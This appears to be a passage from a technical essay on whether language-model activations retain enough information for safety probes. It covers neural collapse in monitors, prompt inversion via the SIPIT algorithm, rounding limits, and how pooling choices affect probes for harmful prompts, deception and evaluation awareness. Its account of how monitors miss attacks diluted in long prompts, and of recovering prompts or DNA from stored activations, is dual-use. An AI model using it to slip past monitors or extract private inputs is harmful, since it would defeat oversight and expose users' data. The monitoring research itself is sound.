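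When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, $R^2$ usually rose slightly. The largest average rise was 0.10, in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The study tested 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, and $R^2$ fell on average in three of the 13. Layers trained to make their input recoverable had a higher $R^2$ than layers with either the original or random weights in nearly every case, so the number of outputs alone does not explain the loss.

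These figures are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from layers that were real bottlenecks. They also leave out the skip connections in ResNets, which work like a transformer's residual stream and can carry information past a convolution that drops it. $R^2$ gives the most weight to whatever varies most, so a faint feature that determines the label could disappear with almost no effect on the score.

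A high $R^2$ can also be misleading because it may reflect a layer's input rather than its learned weights. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, another image classifier, $R^2$ was 0.98 after training on 10 classes of small images and 0.75 after training on 100 classes. Random weights in that layer produced almost the same difference, which suggests that the difference came from the layer's input. Earlier layers in the 10-class network may have already removed most of the variety among images, leaving little to reconstruct.

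### A classifier that stays invertible

An image classifier can be accurate without discarding irrelevant detail before its final classification stage. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this in 2018 with i-RevNet, a network that is invertible up to that stage. On ImageNet, it was about as accurate as an ordinary residual network.

Its blocks can use ReLUs without losing information because each block leaves half of its input unchanged. The block splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

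$$y_1 = x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + F(x_2).$$

The input can be recovered by reading $x_2$ directly from $y_1$ and then calculating $x_1 = y_2 - F(y_1)$. This never requires inverting $F$, so $F$ can be any network, even one that gives many inputs the same output. For example, if $F$ is a ReLU and the input is $(3, -2)$, the ReLU turns −2 into 0 and the output is $(-2, 3)$. The output still contains −2, and subtracting $F(-2) = 0$ from its second number gives back the 3.

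Pooling can't be reversed, so an invertible network can instead reduce an image's height and width by rearranging its pixels. Liu and colleagues do this in their image-restoration network, turning a 4 × 4 grid with one number at each position into a 2 × 2 grid with four numbers at each position. This keeps all 16 numbers, and the following layers can combine values that used to be in different positions.

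i-RevNet shows that a network can classify accurately without losing any information before its last stage. A classifier only needs to arrange its activations so that the final stage can separate the classes. Details that don't affect the class can remain in directions that the final stage ignores, just as a linear probe ignores all directions perpendicular to its weights. The final stage then discards these details all at once.

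This result shows what is possible, but ordinary networks may still lose information early. Invertibility also doesn't guarantee a usable margin, as the leaky ReLU showed. Liu and colleagues point out that an invertible network can remove visible noise from an image by mapping the noise to values extremely close to zero.

### Neural collapse

The clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed has an extreme form in the last layer before a classifier's output. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that if training continues long after a network classifies its training images correctly, the last-layer activations of each class converge toward a single point. They called this neural collapse. If $\mu_y$ is the average activation for class $y$, each training image's activation can be written as

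$$t = \mu_y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ holds everything that distinguishes the image from others in its class. Under neural collapse, $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero.

One of the on-off networks trained by Nothnagel and Geiger came close to this state on images outside its training set. Its last hidden layer had ten units, which allow 1,024 patterns, but by the end of training it carried only slightly more than $\log_2 10$ (about 3.32) bits, the amount needed to identify one of ten equally common digits. This indicates that the layer had mostly settled on ten patterns. The network was 96.8% accurate. Because on-off units can't carry extra information in small differences between values, a probe on this layer could have recovered the digit but almost nothing about how someone had written it.

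Neural collapse could make deep monitors hard to audit, although this is an inference from image classifiers that Papyan and colleagues did not test. Suppose a developer trains a monitor with several hidden layers to separate harmful from harmless prompts. An auditor then trains a second probe on the monitor's last hidden layer to find out whether a flagged prompt concerned hacking or weapons, or whether the monitor had reacted to a suspicious keyword. If the layer has fully collapsed, it carries no more information than the yes-or-no flag, even if it has 256 units. All flagged prompts have the same activation, so the second probe can't distinguish them.

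Partial collapse would leave some differences, but they might be too small to use. Suppose a coordinate is close to 10 for all harmful prompts and differs by 0.01 between two kinds of attack. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighboring values near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding would usually give both kinds the same value. An auditor who saved the activations in a 32-bit format as the monitor computed them might still be able to tell the two kinds apart.

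How closely a real monitor's activations collapse to one point per class would depend on how long its developer trained it, and prompts unlike the training data may not land near either point. An auditor can check for collapse by using prompts the monitor has not seen and comparing the spread of its activations within each class to the distance between the class averages. If the spread is very small by comparison, the auditor should read an earlier layer of the monitor, or the activations of the monitored model itself, which the monitor's training does not change.

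## Recovering a prompt from a language model's activations

A monitor whose activations have collapsed to two points retains almost nothing about a prompt except whether it was flagged, while the monitored model's activations retain far more. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for almost all possible weights, a decoder-only transformer gives every prompt within its context length a different last-token activation. In exact arithmetic, that activation alone identifies the whole prompt.

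"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" concludes that a probe cannot fail because the activations lack the information. But its proof assumes infinite precision, and in practice activations are rounded. The conclusion is useful to an operator only if the differences between the activations of different prompts are large enough to survive rounding and simple enough for a probe to read.

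### Why different prompts almost never collide

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $r(s;\theta)$ the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $s$. Two different prompts collide if they have the same $r$. The proof first shows that collisions require very special weights, and then that neither random initialization nor training produces such weights.

Most modern language models use smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU. These functions are real-analytic, meaning a power series reproduces them exactly near any point. Attention and normalization are also real-analytic, as is any combination of these steps, so $r(s;\theta)$ is a real-analytic function of the weights.

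A toy model with two weights shows why the choice of activation function matters. Prompt A's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1)$ and prompt B's is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2)$. Both are zero, and so identical, whenever both weights are negative, which covers a quarter of all possible pairs of weights. If we replace the ReLU with a GELU, the activations are equal only along curves, such as the line $w_1=w_2$. These curves have no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on them.

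For a full transformer, consider the squared distance between two prompts' activations,

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off everything except the token and position embeddings. If the first difference comes earlier, they set one attention head to copy the token at that position to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with no volume also has no volume, so random initial weights avoid every collision with probability 1.

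Training could still undo this if it moved many different starting weights to values that cause a collision. Take a model with one weight and the loss $\theta^2/2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weight to $(1-\eta)\theta$. With $\eta=1$, every starting weight becomes 0 in a single step. With $\eta=0.5$, an interval of starting weights only shrinks to half its length. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that steps of size strictly between 0 and 1 never turn a region of weights that has volume into one that has none, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps.

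They checked 18 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, and all used real-analytic activation functions. Someone could still build a model by hand in which two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss extends the argument to the last-token activation at every layer and to other smooth training methods such as Adam. He notes that the proof does not cover training steps that clip or round the weights, and that real computers round all weights.

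This theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be injective. That result covers every possible input vector. A language model only has to separate a finite number of prompts, so its layers can merge many vectors that no prompt produces.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a general text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all roughly 5 billion pairs. No pair collided at any layer of any model. The table gives the smallest distance they found in three of the models.

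| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

All of these are well above the paper's collision threshold of 0.000001. Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.274 as the minimum for Llama's last layer, so the exact figure is unclear. The closest pairs inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

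The distances increase with depth, but this does not necessarily make the later layers easier to read. Von Strauss found a similar increase in his tests and traced it mostly to the activations getting longer. When he divided the distances by the activations' average length, they were roughly the same at every layer. Common number formats also round large values more coarsely than small ones, so scaling up an activation does not protect its details from rounding.

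For a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the resulting activations. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. That count is consistent with Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary is about a fifth as large, so its count should be much lower.

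Another test, more informative for monitoring, placed 10,000 different 50-token openings from Wikipedia before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" regardless of the opening, so predicting it requires no information about the opening. Even so, the closest two activations in Llama's last layer were 6.2 apart, which shows that the last token's activation still contained some information about text that was irrelevant to the next word.

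None of these tests systematically covered pairs of long prompts that differ by a single token near the beginning, which is the hardest case for a last-token probe. The 343-billion-pair search changed only the final token, which has the most direct effect on the last activation.

### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers prompts. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT can find the first token by running candidates through the model until one reproduces the first activation. It then keeps that token fixed and tries candidates for the second position, and so on to the end of the prompt.

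Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that "a" matches the first activation. It then runs the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that "ab" matches the second activation.

SIPIT needs at most $T \times V$ trials to recover a prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. It usually needs far fewer because it uses the gradient of the mismatch to decide which candidates to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ten of the prompts were random tokens instead of sentences. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. An earlier method that adjusts the whole prompt at once recovered none of the prompts.

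SIPIT also recovered 10-token prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. For Llama, it tried around 270 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary (about 0.2%) for each prompt token.

SIPIT is this fast because it has the activations at every position. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, it needs at most about a million trials, because each activation leaves only one unknown token once the earlier tokens are known. A search with only the last activation would face about $10^{94}$ possible prompts, with no way to confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last activation is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the activations at every position, relies on the theorem for the uniqueness of the answer, and treats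 efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

SIPIT runs the monitored model again for each candidate token and checks whether the resulting activations match, while a probe makes one small calculation on the activations it receives. SIPIT's success is therefore not evidence that a linear probe, or even a deep one, could extract the same information.

A developer might save activations at every token to train probes later, and anyone with those activations and the model's weights could recover what users wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should have the same legal protection as the prompts themselves.

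### Reading one activation alone

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, give an idea of how much a trained reader can recover from one activation. Their reader receives the model's next-token probabilities, but these contain nearly the same information as the final activation $h$. If the model computes the score of token $i$ as $u_i\cdot h$ and then applies a softmax, the probabilities of any two tokens satisfy

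$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(u_i-u_j)\cdot h.$$

Each ratio gives one linear equation in $h$. With as many independent ratios as $h$ has coordinates, the reader can recover $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the next-token probabilities are also different for every prompt, under the same kind of assumptions as the original theorem.

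Nazir and colleagues trained a language model to write out a hidden prompt from another model's next-token probabilities. They tested the trained model on Llama 2 Chat, with prompts like those in its training set and with two other kinds. The table shows how often it recovered the exact prompt from the probabilities for one generated token and from those for 64.

| Test prompts | One token | 64 tokens |
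|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training set | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | 1.5% | 13.0% |

Exact recovery is a strict measure. The reader's one-token reconstructions of the code requests had an average token overlap score (F1) of 68 out of 100, so the reader recovered much of the content even when it got some words wrong.

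The gain from reading more tokens illustrates usable information. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the prompt determined its whole reply. If the first set of probabilities already identifies the prompt, later sets add no information in exact arithmetic. Yet including them raised exact recovery of code requests from 3% to 60%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that some parts of the prompt may not become apparent until later in the reply. A monitor that reads activations while the model answers could also benefit from reading more tokens, but it would raise its flag later.

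### How much noise the differences survive

Von Strauss proves that if the two closest activations in a set are a distance $m$ apart, every prompt remains distinguishable as long as each activation moves by less than $m/2$. Errors of $m/2$ or more remove this guarantee because they could move both activations to the midpoint between them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar limit for SIPIT, where the error at each position must be less than half the smallest gap between the activations of different candidate tokens.

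For the 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest gap between any two prompts is 0.620 in the last layer, which would allow errors of up to 0.31. In the first layer, the smallest gap is 0.001, which would allow errors of only up to 0.0005. These limits apply to the closest pair, and most pairs would remain distinguishable with much larger errors.

Rounding is one source of error. If we round each of $d$ coordinates to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, no coordinate moves by more than $\delta/2$, and the activation as a whole moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding therefore cannot cause a collision if

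$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so $\sqrt d$ is 64. The published gaps would guarantee safety for rounding steps below about 0.01 in the last layer and 0.000016 in the first. Coarser rounding might also be safe, since errors in different coordinates rarely combine in the worst possible way.

Von Strauss tested whether different prompts produce identical activations in several Llama-3 and Qwen models, using prompts from film reviews and web text. He found none that did when the models ran in bfloat16, or after rounding the activations to 8 bits per coordinate. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

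Von Strauss deliberately used a simple rounding method, with one step size for an entire layer based on the largest coordinate $R$ in any prompt's activation. With 4 bits, every coordinate smaller than $R/15$ became zero, so one extreme value could cause most of the others to be rounded to zero. He notes that separate scales for different coordinates might do less damage. An operator who compresses stored activations should therefore check the compression method as well as the number of bits.

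Nikolaou and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distance between activations. This result is consistent with von Strauss, because a model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded activations. The result is not evidence that rounding the activations themselves is safe.

A linear probe also has a smaller margin than these distances suggest, because two prompts' activations could be 6 apart but differ by only 0.01 along the probe's direction $w$.

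### Long prompts and a vector of fixed size

A last-token activation has the same number of coordinates however long the prompt is. With exact real numbers this sets no limit on the number of prompts it can distinguish, but with rounded numbers it does. The following calculation is arithmetic, not a published result. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has

$$4{,}096\times16=65{,}536\ \text{bits}$$

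and can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs up to 17 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must collide.

Nearly all of those prompts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Natural text is much more predictable, so it takes far fewer bits per token. If we assume 3 bits, the limit rises to about 21,800 tokens. At the same rate, a million-token prompt would contain 3 million bits, and its last-token activation could hold about 2% of them. The limit does not affect methods such as SIPIT that use every token's activation, because each extra token adds another 65,536 bits of activation.

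A one-bit label would always fit in the last activation. The calculation shows only that this activation must lose some distinctions between very long prompts, not which ones.

Activations can lose information about a prompt well before the vector is full. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that certain different inputs produce last-token activations that are arbitrarily close together. A model then can't respond differently to those inputs, which leads to errors in tasks such as counting and copying. The paper also shows that a model can lose sensitivity to specific tokens in its input.

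A simplified attention head shows how this can happen. It gives every token equal weight and averages a coordinate that is 0 for one important token and 1 for all others. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, its output is $1-1/n$ if the important token is present and 1 if it is not. These outputs differ at any prompt length, but the largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, and anything between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to 1. Both outputs therefore round to 1 once the prompt is longer than 512 tokens. A real model has many heads, and some may give the important token much more than an equal share of the weight.

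Activations for different prompts can get closer and closer without ever being equal, so near-collapse is compatible with the injectivity theorem. Measurements on natural text don't show a general collapse. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts' activations grew with prompt length at first and then leveled off. Von Strauss tested prompts of 16 to 512 tokens in larger models and found that the distances between nearest neighbors stayed roughly stable relative to the activations' average norm.

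Von Strauss found that another measure fell as prompts got longer. He took random pairs of prompts, divided the distance between their activations by the number of positions at which their tokens differed, and looked at the lowest 1% of results. He interprets the decline as a sign that long prompts are closer to being indistinguishable. But two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so this method divides the distance by almost 512 for the longest prompts and almost 16 for the shortest. The result would fall about thirtyfold even if the activations stayed equally far apart.

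Operators therefore have little direct evidence about the case that matters most to them, in which a few tokens decide whether a long prompt is harmful. Sampling unrelated texts can't provide this evidence, and the prompts in these tests were far shorter than the million tokens in the pooling example.

### Recovering DNA from an average

A mean-pooled probe receives an average of many activations, so the theorem about last-token activations does not apply to it. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested how much of a DNA sequence an attacker could reconstruct from such an average. They used three models trained on DNA, which is written as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Institutions sometimes share averages of these models' activations instead of the raw DNA.

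For each model, the researchers trained a decoder on millions of short sequences from the human reference genome, together with their averaged activations, and tested it on sequences it had not seen. To score each reconstruction, they divided the number of single-letter edits needed to correct it by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. Random guesses scored between 0.34 and 0.44.

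For Nucleotide Transformer v2, the score was 0.98 at 10 letters and 0.68 at 100. Evo 2 scored almost 1.00 at 15 letters and 0.67 at 100. The third model, DNABERT-2, was much harder to invert, with scores of 0.56 at 10 letters and 0.51 at 100. At 10 letters, the training data contained 86% of all possible sequences, so that test was less demanding. At 15 letters it contained less than 0.1%, so Evo 2's near-perfect score can't come from memorization.

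The decoders could work out the order of the letters from an average because, as with text, each activation already reflects its surroundings.

A 100-letter sequence has at most 200 bits, and Nucleotide Transformer's average has 1,024 coordinates, so lack of space does not explain the lower scores at that length. The differences between the averages of different sequences may have become too small to read, or the decoder may not have been good enough. The decoders for Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer were still improving when Kreuer and colleagues stopped training, so the scores underestimate what a better decoder could recover.

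They also tested whether the reconstructions could identify a person among 1,000 candidates. The attacker had 25-letter sequences from places in the genome where people often differ, and knew where each one came from. For Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer, 32 such places were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time. DNABERT-2's individual reconstructions were poor, but 256 places were enough to do the same. Many poor reconstructions can therefore answer one specific question reliably when combined. Similarly, a monitor may predict its label well from an average that would give a very poor reconstruction of the prompt.

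These sequences were at most 100 letters long, however. The result shows that averaging doesn't necessarily destroy order or detail, but averaging still dilutes the signal from a short attack in a very long prompt.

### Whether missing information can explain a failed probe

Nikolaou and colleagues write that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing." This is correct for an ideal reader of an unrounded last-token activation if the prompt alone determines the label. It usefully corrects the idea that a transformer's nonlinear layers must have destroyed whatever a probe can't find.

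The claim is much too broad for probes in general. It does not apply to a probe that reads a token that comes before the attack, or to one that loses the relevant difference in a narrow first layer or a pooling step. It also does not apply when rounding has made the activations identical, as in the 4-bit test.

Even where the claim holds, it does little to help an operator choose what to read. The theorem also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights. That model's last-token activation identifies the prompt, and therefore determines whether the prompt is an attack, but nobody would expect a small probe to read the answer from it. Training makes some information much easier to use, but injectivity doesn't measure this, because it holds both before and after training.

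The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the information in an activation. In the earlier experiment with words and keys, the linear probe became much less accurate when the filler text was longer, although in exact arithmetic the activation would still have identified the correct word. The fall could mean that the differences between words had become too small, or that the model had encoded them in a way a linear probe can't read, and each problem would need a different remedy.

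To check whether the last-token activation still reflects an attack, an operator can build pairs of long prompts that are identical except that one contains the attack and the other has harmless text of the same length in its place. The operator can then compare the distance between the two last-token activations with the changes that rounding causes. If the distance is no larger than those changes, a better probe on the same activation is unlikely to help, and the operator should read activations closer to the attack. If it is much larger, the activation does reflect the difference, and a different probe or more training data may be enough to detect the attack. A large distance doesn't guarantee this, since the activations may reflect the change of wording without making its harmfulness easy to read.

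## Controlled comparisons of probes on the same activations

Two long prompts can have last-token activations that are far apart, and a particular probe may still give both the same score. Researchers run controlled comparisons to find out which probes can use such differences. They keep the monitored model and the labeled examples fixed, change one choice in the probe, and compare accuracy on held-out examples. If two probes read the same activations and one does better, the activations must contain the information that the better probe used.

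Scores from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing probes when the studies also differ in model, behavior, metric and choice of token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that common beliefs about how to fit and pool probes rest on such studies. It therefore tested two ways of fitting a probe and three ways of pooling on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. The best pooling rule depended on the behavior and the data.

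### AUROC

Most of these studies measure accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples that a monitor catches against the share of negative examples that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. This area is the ranking probability introduced earlier, with a tie counting as half:

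$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac12 P(s^+ = s^-),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the positive and the negative example. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores. Sarfati and colleagues note that stretching or squeezing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so a probe can rank examples well while reporting badly wrong probabilities.

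Equal steps in AUROC are not equally hard to gain. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are $d'$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 then takes about ten times as much extra separation as going from 0.60 to 0.61.

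AUROC also averages in detection rates at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.916 on their test data, but the best probe in that study caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the others. If 10 conversations in every 1,000 were high-stakes, it would catch about four of them and raise about ten false alarms.

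### Pooling rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared every pooling rule in the earlier table except covariance pooling, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe three times on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, half of which described situations that could lead to serious harm. The six test sets were deliberately different, and included real conversations with a chatbot, medical records and tool-use transcripts.

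The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. Attention led on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum and rolling-mean probes nearly matched the best probes on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where specific words may determine how high the stakes are. That set has only 86 test examples, so the near match is weak evidence.

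The ranking may partly depend on the choice of layer. The researchers picked layer 31 by cross-validation with an early probe design, and a last-token probe might have done better at another layer. They also warn that more tuning could change the ranking.

In one example, a pooling step lost information that the probe had already extracted. In a prompt about a jammer, the attention probe gave the word "jammer" a high danger score. But it gave the largest weights to "research" and "purposes", which had low danger scores, so the weighted average came out as low-stakes. Another prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. The harmless request lowered the score, as expected from dilution.

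### Where the last token did better

A different task reversed the result for the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested three models on whether an answer to a question is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. The table shows the AUROC for the last token and how much it changed under the other two rules. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

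| Task | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

The maximum column uses the direction the researchers fitted on last tokens, so, as they caution, it is not a fair test of maximum pooling. For the mean column, they fitted a new direction on averaged activations, so it compares two probes that were each fitted to their own input.

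The mean did slightly better on sentiment in all three models, but the gains were too small to be significant. Because the models read the same reviews, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. A review expresses its sentiment throughout, so averaging loses little. Whether an answer is true may become clear only at the last token, when the answer is complete. In the high-stakes conversations, the decisive remark could come many turns before the end. These explanations fit the results, but neither study tested them by varying the position of the evidence.

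### Deciding which tokens enter the pool

The choice of which tokens to pool can matter as much as the rule for combining them. In the high-stakes training data of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 53% of the tokens in an example were formatting markers that were the same in both classes. They diluted the pooled signal, so the researchers left them out. An operator who pools over an entire formatted conversation could lose signal in the same way without noticing.

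For deception, the pool covered only the assistant's reply. One test set has 27 scenarios in which the user's question and the assistant's reply are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the background in the system prompt makes the reply a lie. A monitor that read only the text of the reply would score exactly 0.5. A probe on the same tokens can do better because attention has brought information about the background into their activations.

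That test set is too small to rank pooling rules. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.8 measured on 27 examples of each class has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12. The researchers added a second set of 742 role-playing examples, for which the margin would be about 0.03.

Sarfati and colleagues pooled activations over a much longer span of text. They trained mean, attention and covariance probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real event would turn out to be correct. In tests on two GLM models, the probes read the question and the model's written reasoning, up to the start of the final answer. The training set had 11,835 attempts at 3,945 questions.

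One paper argues that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains. In exact arithmetic, the last activation almost always identifies the whole text, so the claim can only be about what a probe can use or what survives rounding. The paper's main result is that probes gave much better calibrated probabilities than the models stated in words, but this isn't evidence that pooling recovers signal. A forecaster who always says 90% and is right 60% of the time could become calibrated by saying 60%, without learning anything about which forecasts are wrong.

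Pooling over written reasoning also risks leakage, because the reasoning may contain the model's answer or stated confidence before the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues therefore also examined subsets without such statements. For one model, only 423 usable attempts remained.

### Layer and token position

When researchers compare layers or token positions, the probes no longer receive the same input, so a difference in their results can come from what each activation holds. For example, in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, without flagging the change. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish these prompts from correct ones in five versions of Qwen and Llama models.

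At the embedding layer, the last-token probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in every model. No other probe on the same activations could have done better, because the embedding depends only on the token at that position, and both versions of a prompt end in the same words. After one layer, the AUROC rose by 0.38 to 0.41 because attention could bring in evidence from the earlier step. At the best layer, it was above 0.98.

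A mean-pooled probe doesn't rely on attention to move information about the wrong number to other tokens, because the number is one of the tokens in the average. Goel and colleagues found that mean pooling was informative even in shallow layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it gave the study's highest score, 0.997.

The best layer varied between models. For last-token and mean-pooled probes combined, accuracy peaked 39% of the way through Llama-3.2-3B and 64% of the way through the standard version of Qwen3-4B. The exact choice of layer may matter little near the peak. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested ten depths in each of three models, and the layer chosen in advance, 44% of the way through, was on average within 0.004 AUROC of the best.

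Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a less regular pattern. They examined whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in last-token activations across 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

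All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron-49B, the last-token score reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers, then stayed near chance. But when Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt too. An operator who had tried only a last-token probe in those layers might have concluded that the information was missing there.

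The last-token activations in the middle layers may still have encoded the distinction, but along a direction that 16 short prompts didn't reveal. The early-layer score could also reflect something simpler, such as the words that benchmark questions tend to end with. A probe trained on last tokens from many varied examples would help separate these explanations.

In several layers, especially of the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. Consistent errors still carry information. If a probe ranks 70% of pairs in the wrong order, reversing its sign gives an AUROC of 0.7. Such a probe has found a direction that distinguishes the test prompts, but it learned the wrong sign from the training examples.

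### Linear, multilayer and polynomial probes

The pooling comparisons above used probes that are linear in each token's activation. Adding hidden layers can improve accuracy only slightly on easy tasks, as Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results showed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained linear probes and probes with one or three hidden layers of 256 units on film reviews and spam messages. Across all three depths and four token positions, accuracy ranged from 74% to 87% on the reviews and from 91% to 99% on the spam messages. Depth can therefore account for at most 13 points on the reviews and 8 on the spam messages, and some of each range must come from other differences, such as token position.

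A polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the linear score:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i\le j} Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \cdots$$

A probe needs only one such term, $x_1x_2$, to read the same-sign label that a linear probe couldn't read earlier, because the product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't.

A probe that uses every square and pairwise product of an activation's coordinates needs about 32 million weights for an activation with 8,000 coordinates, so a designer must restrict these terms in some way or the probe will easily memorize its training set. Oldfield and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 called a truncated polynomial classifier. McKenzie and colleagues describe it as a way for a single monitor to vary how much computation it uses. An operator could calculate the linear part for every prompt and add higher-order terms only where needed.

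A more flexible probe can fit patterns in its training data that don't hold on shifted data. It also needs more examples, as the pooling comparison by McKenzie and colleagues showed. Their attention probe learns two vectors, while their mean probe learns one. With small training sets, the mean probe did best on their shifted test data. The attention probe did better only once it had enough examples.

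### Gaps caused by training

The softmax probe also needed more data than the mean probe, although both have the same number of learned weights. A larger training set let training find better weights, but it did not change the probe's formula or the information that the formula can preserve. A gap between two probes can therefore come from training, even when one appears to discard more information.

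The pooling rule also affects how easily a probe learns. Each training example adjusts a maximum-pooled probe's weights only through the example's highest-scoring token, while every token contributes in a mean-pooled probe. A maximum-pooled probe may therefore score badly because it learned less from the same examples, and a researcher who sees only the final AUROC could mistake this for information lost in pooling.

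The effect of the fitting method can be larger than that of any pooling rule in these studies. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a family of linear probes with directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

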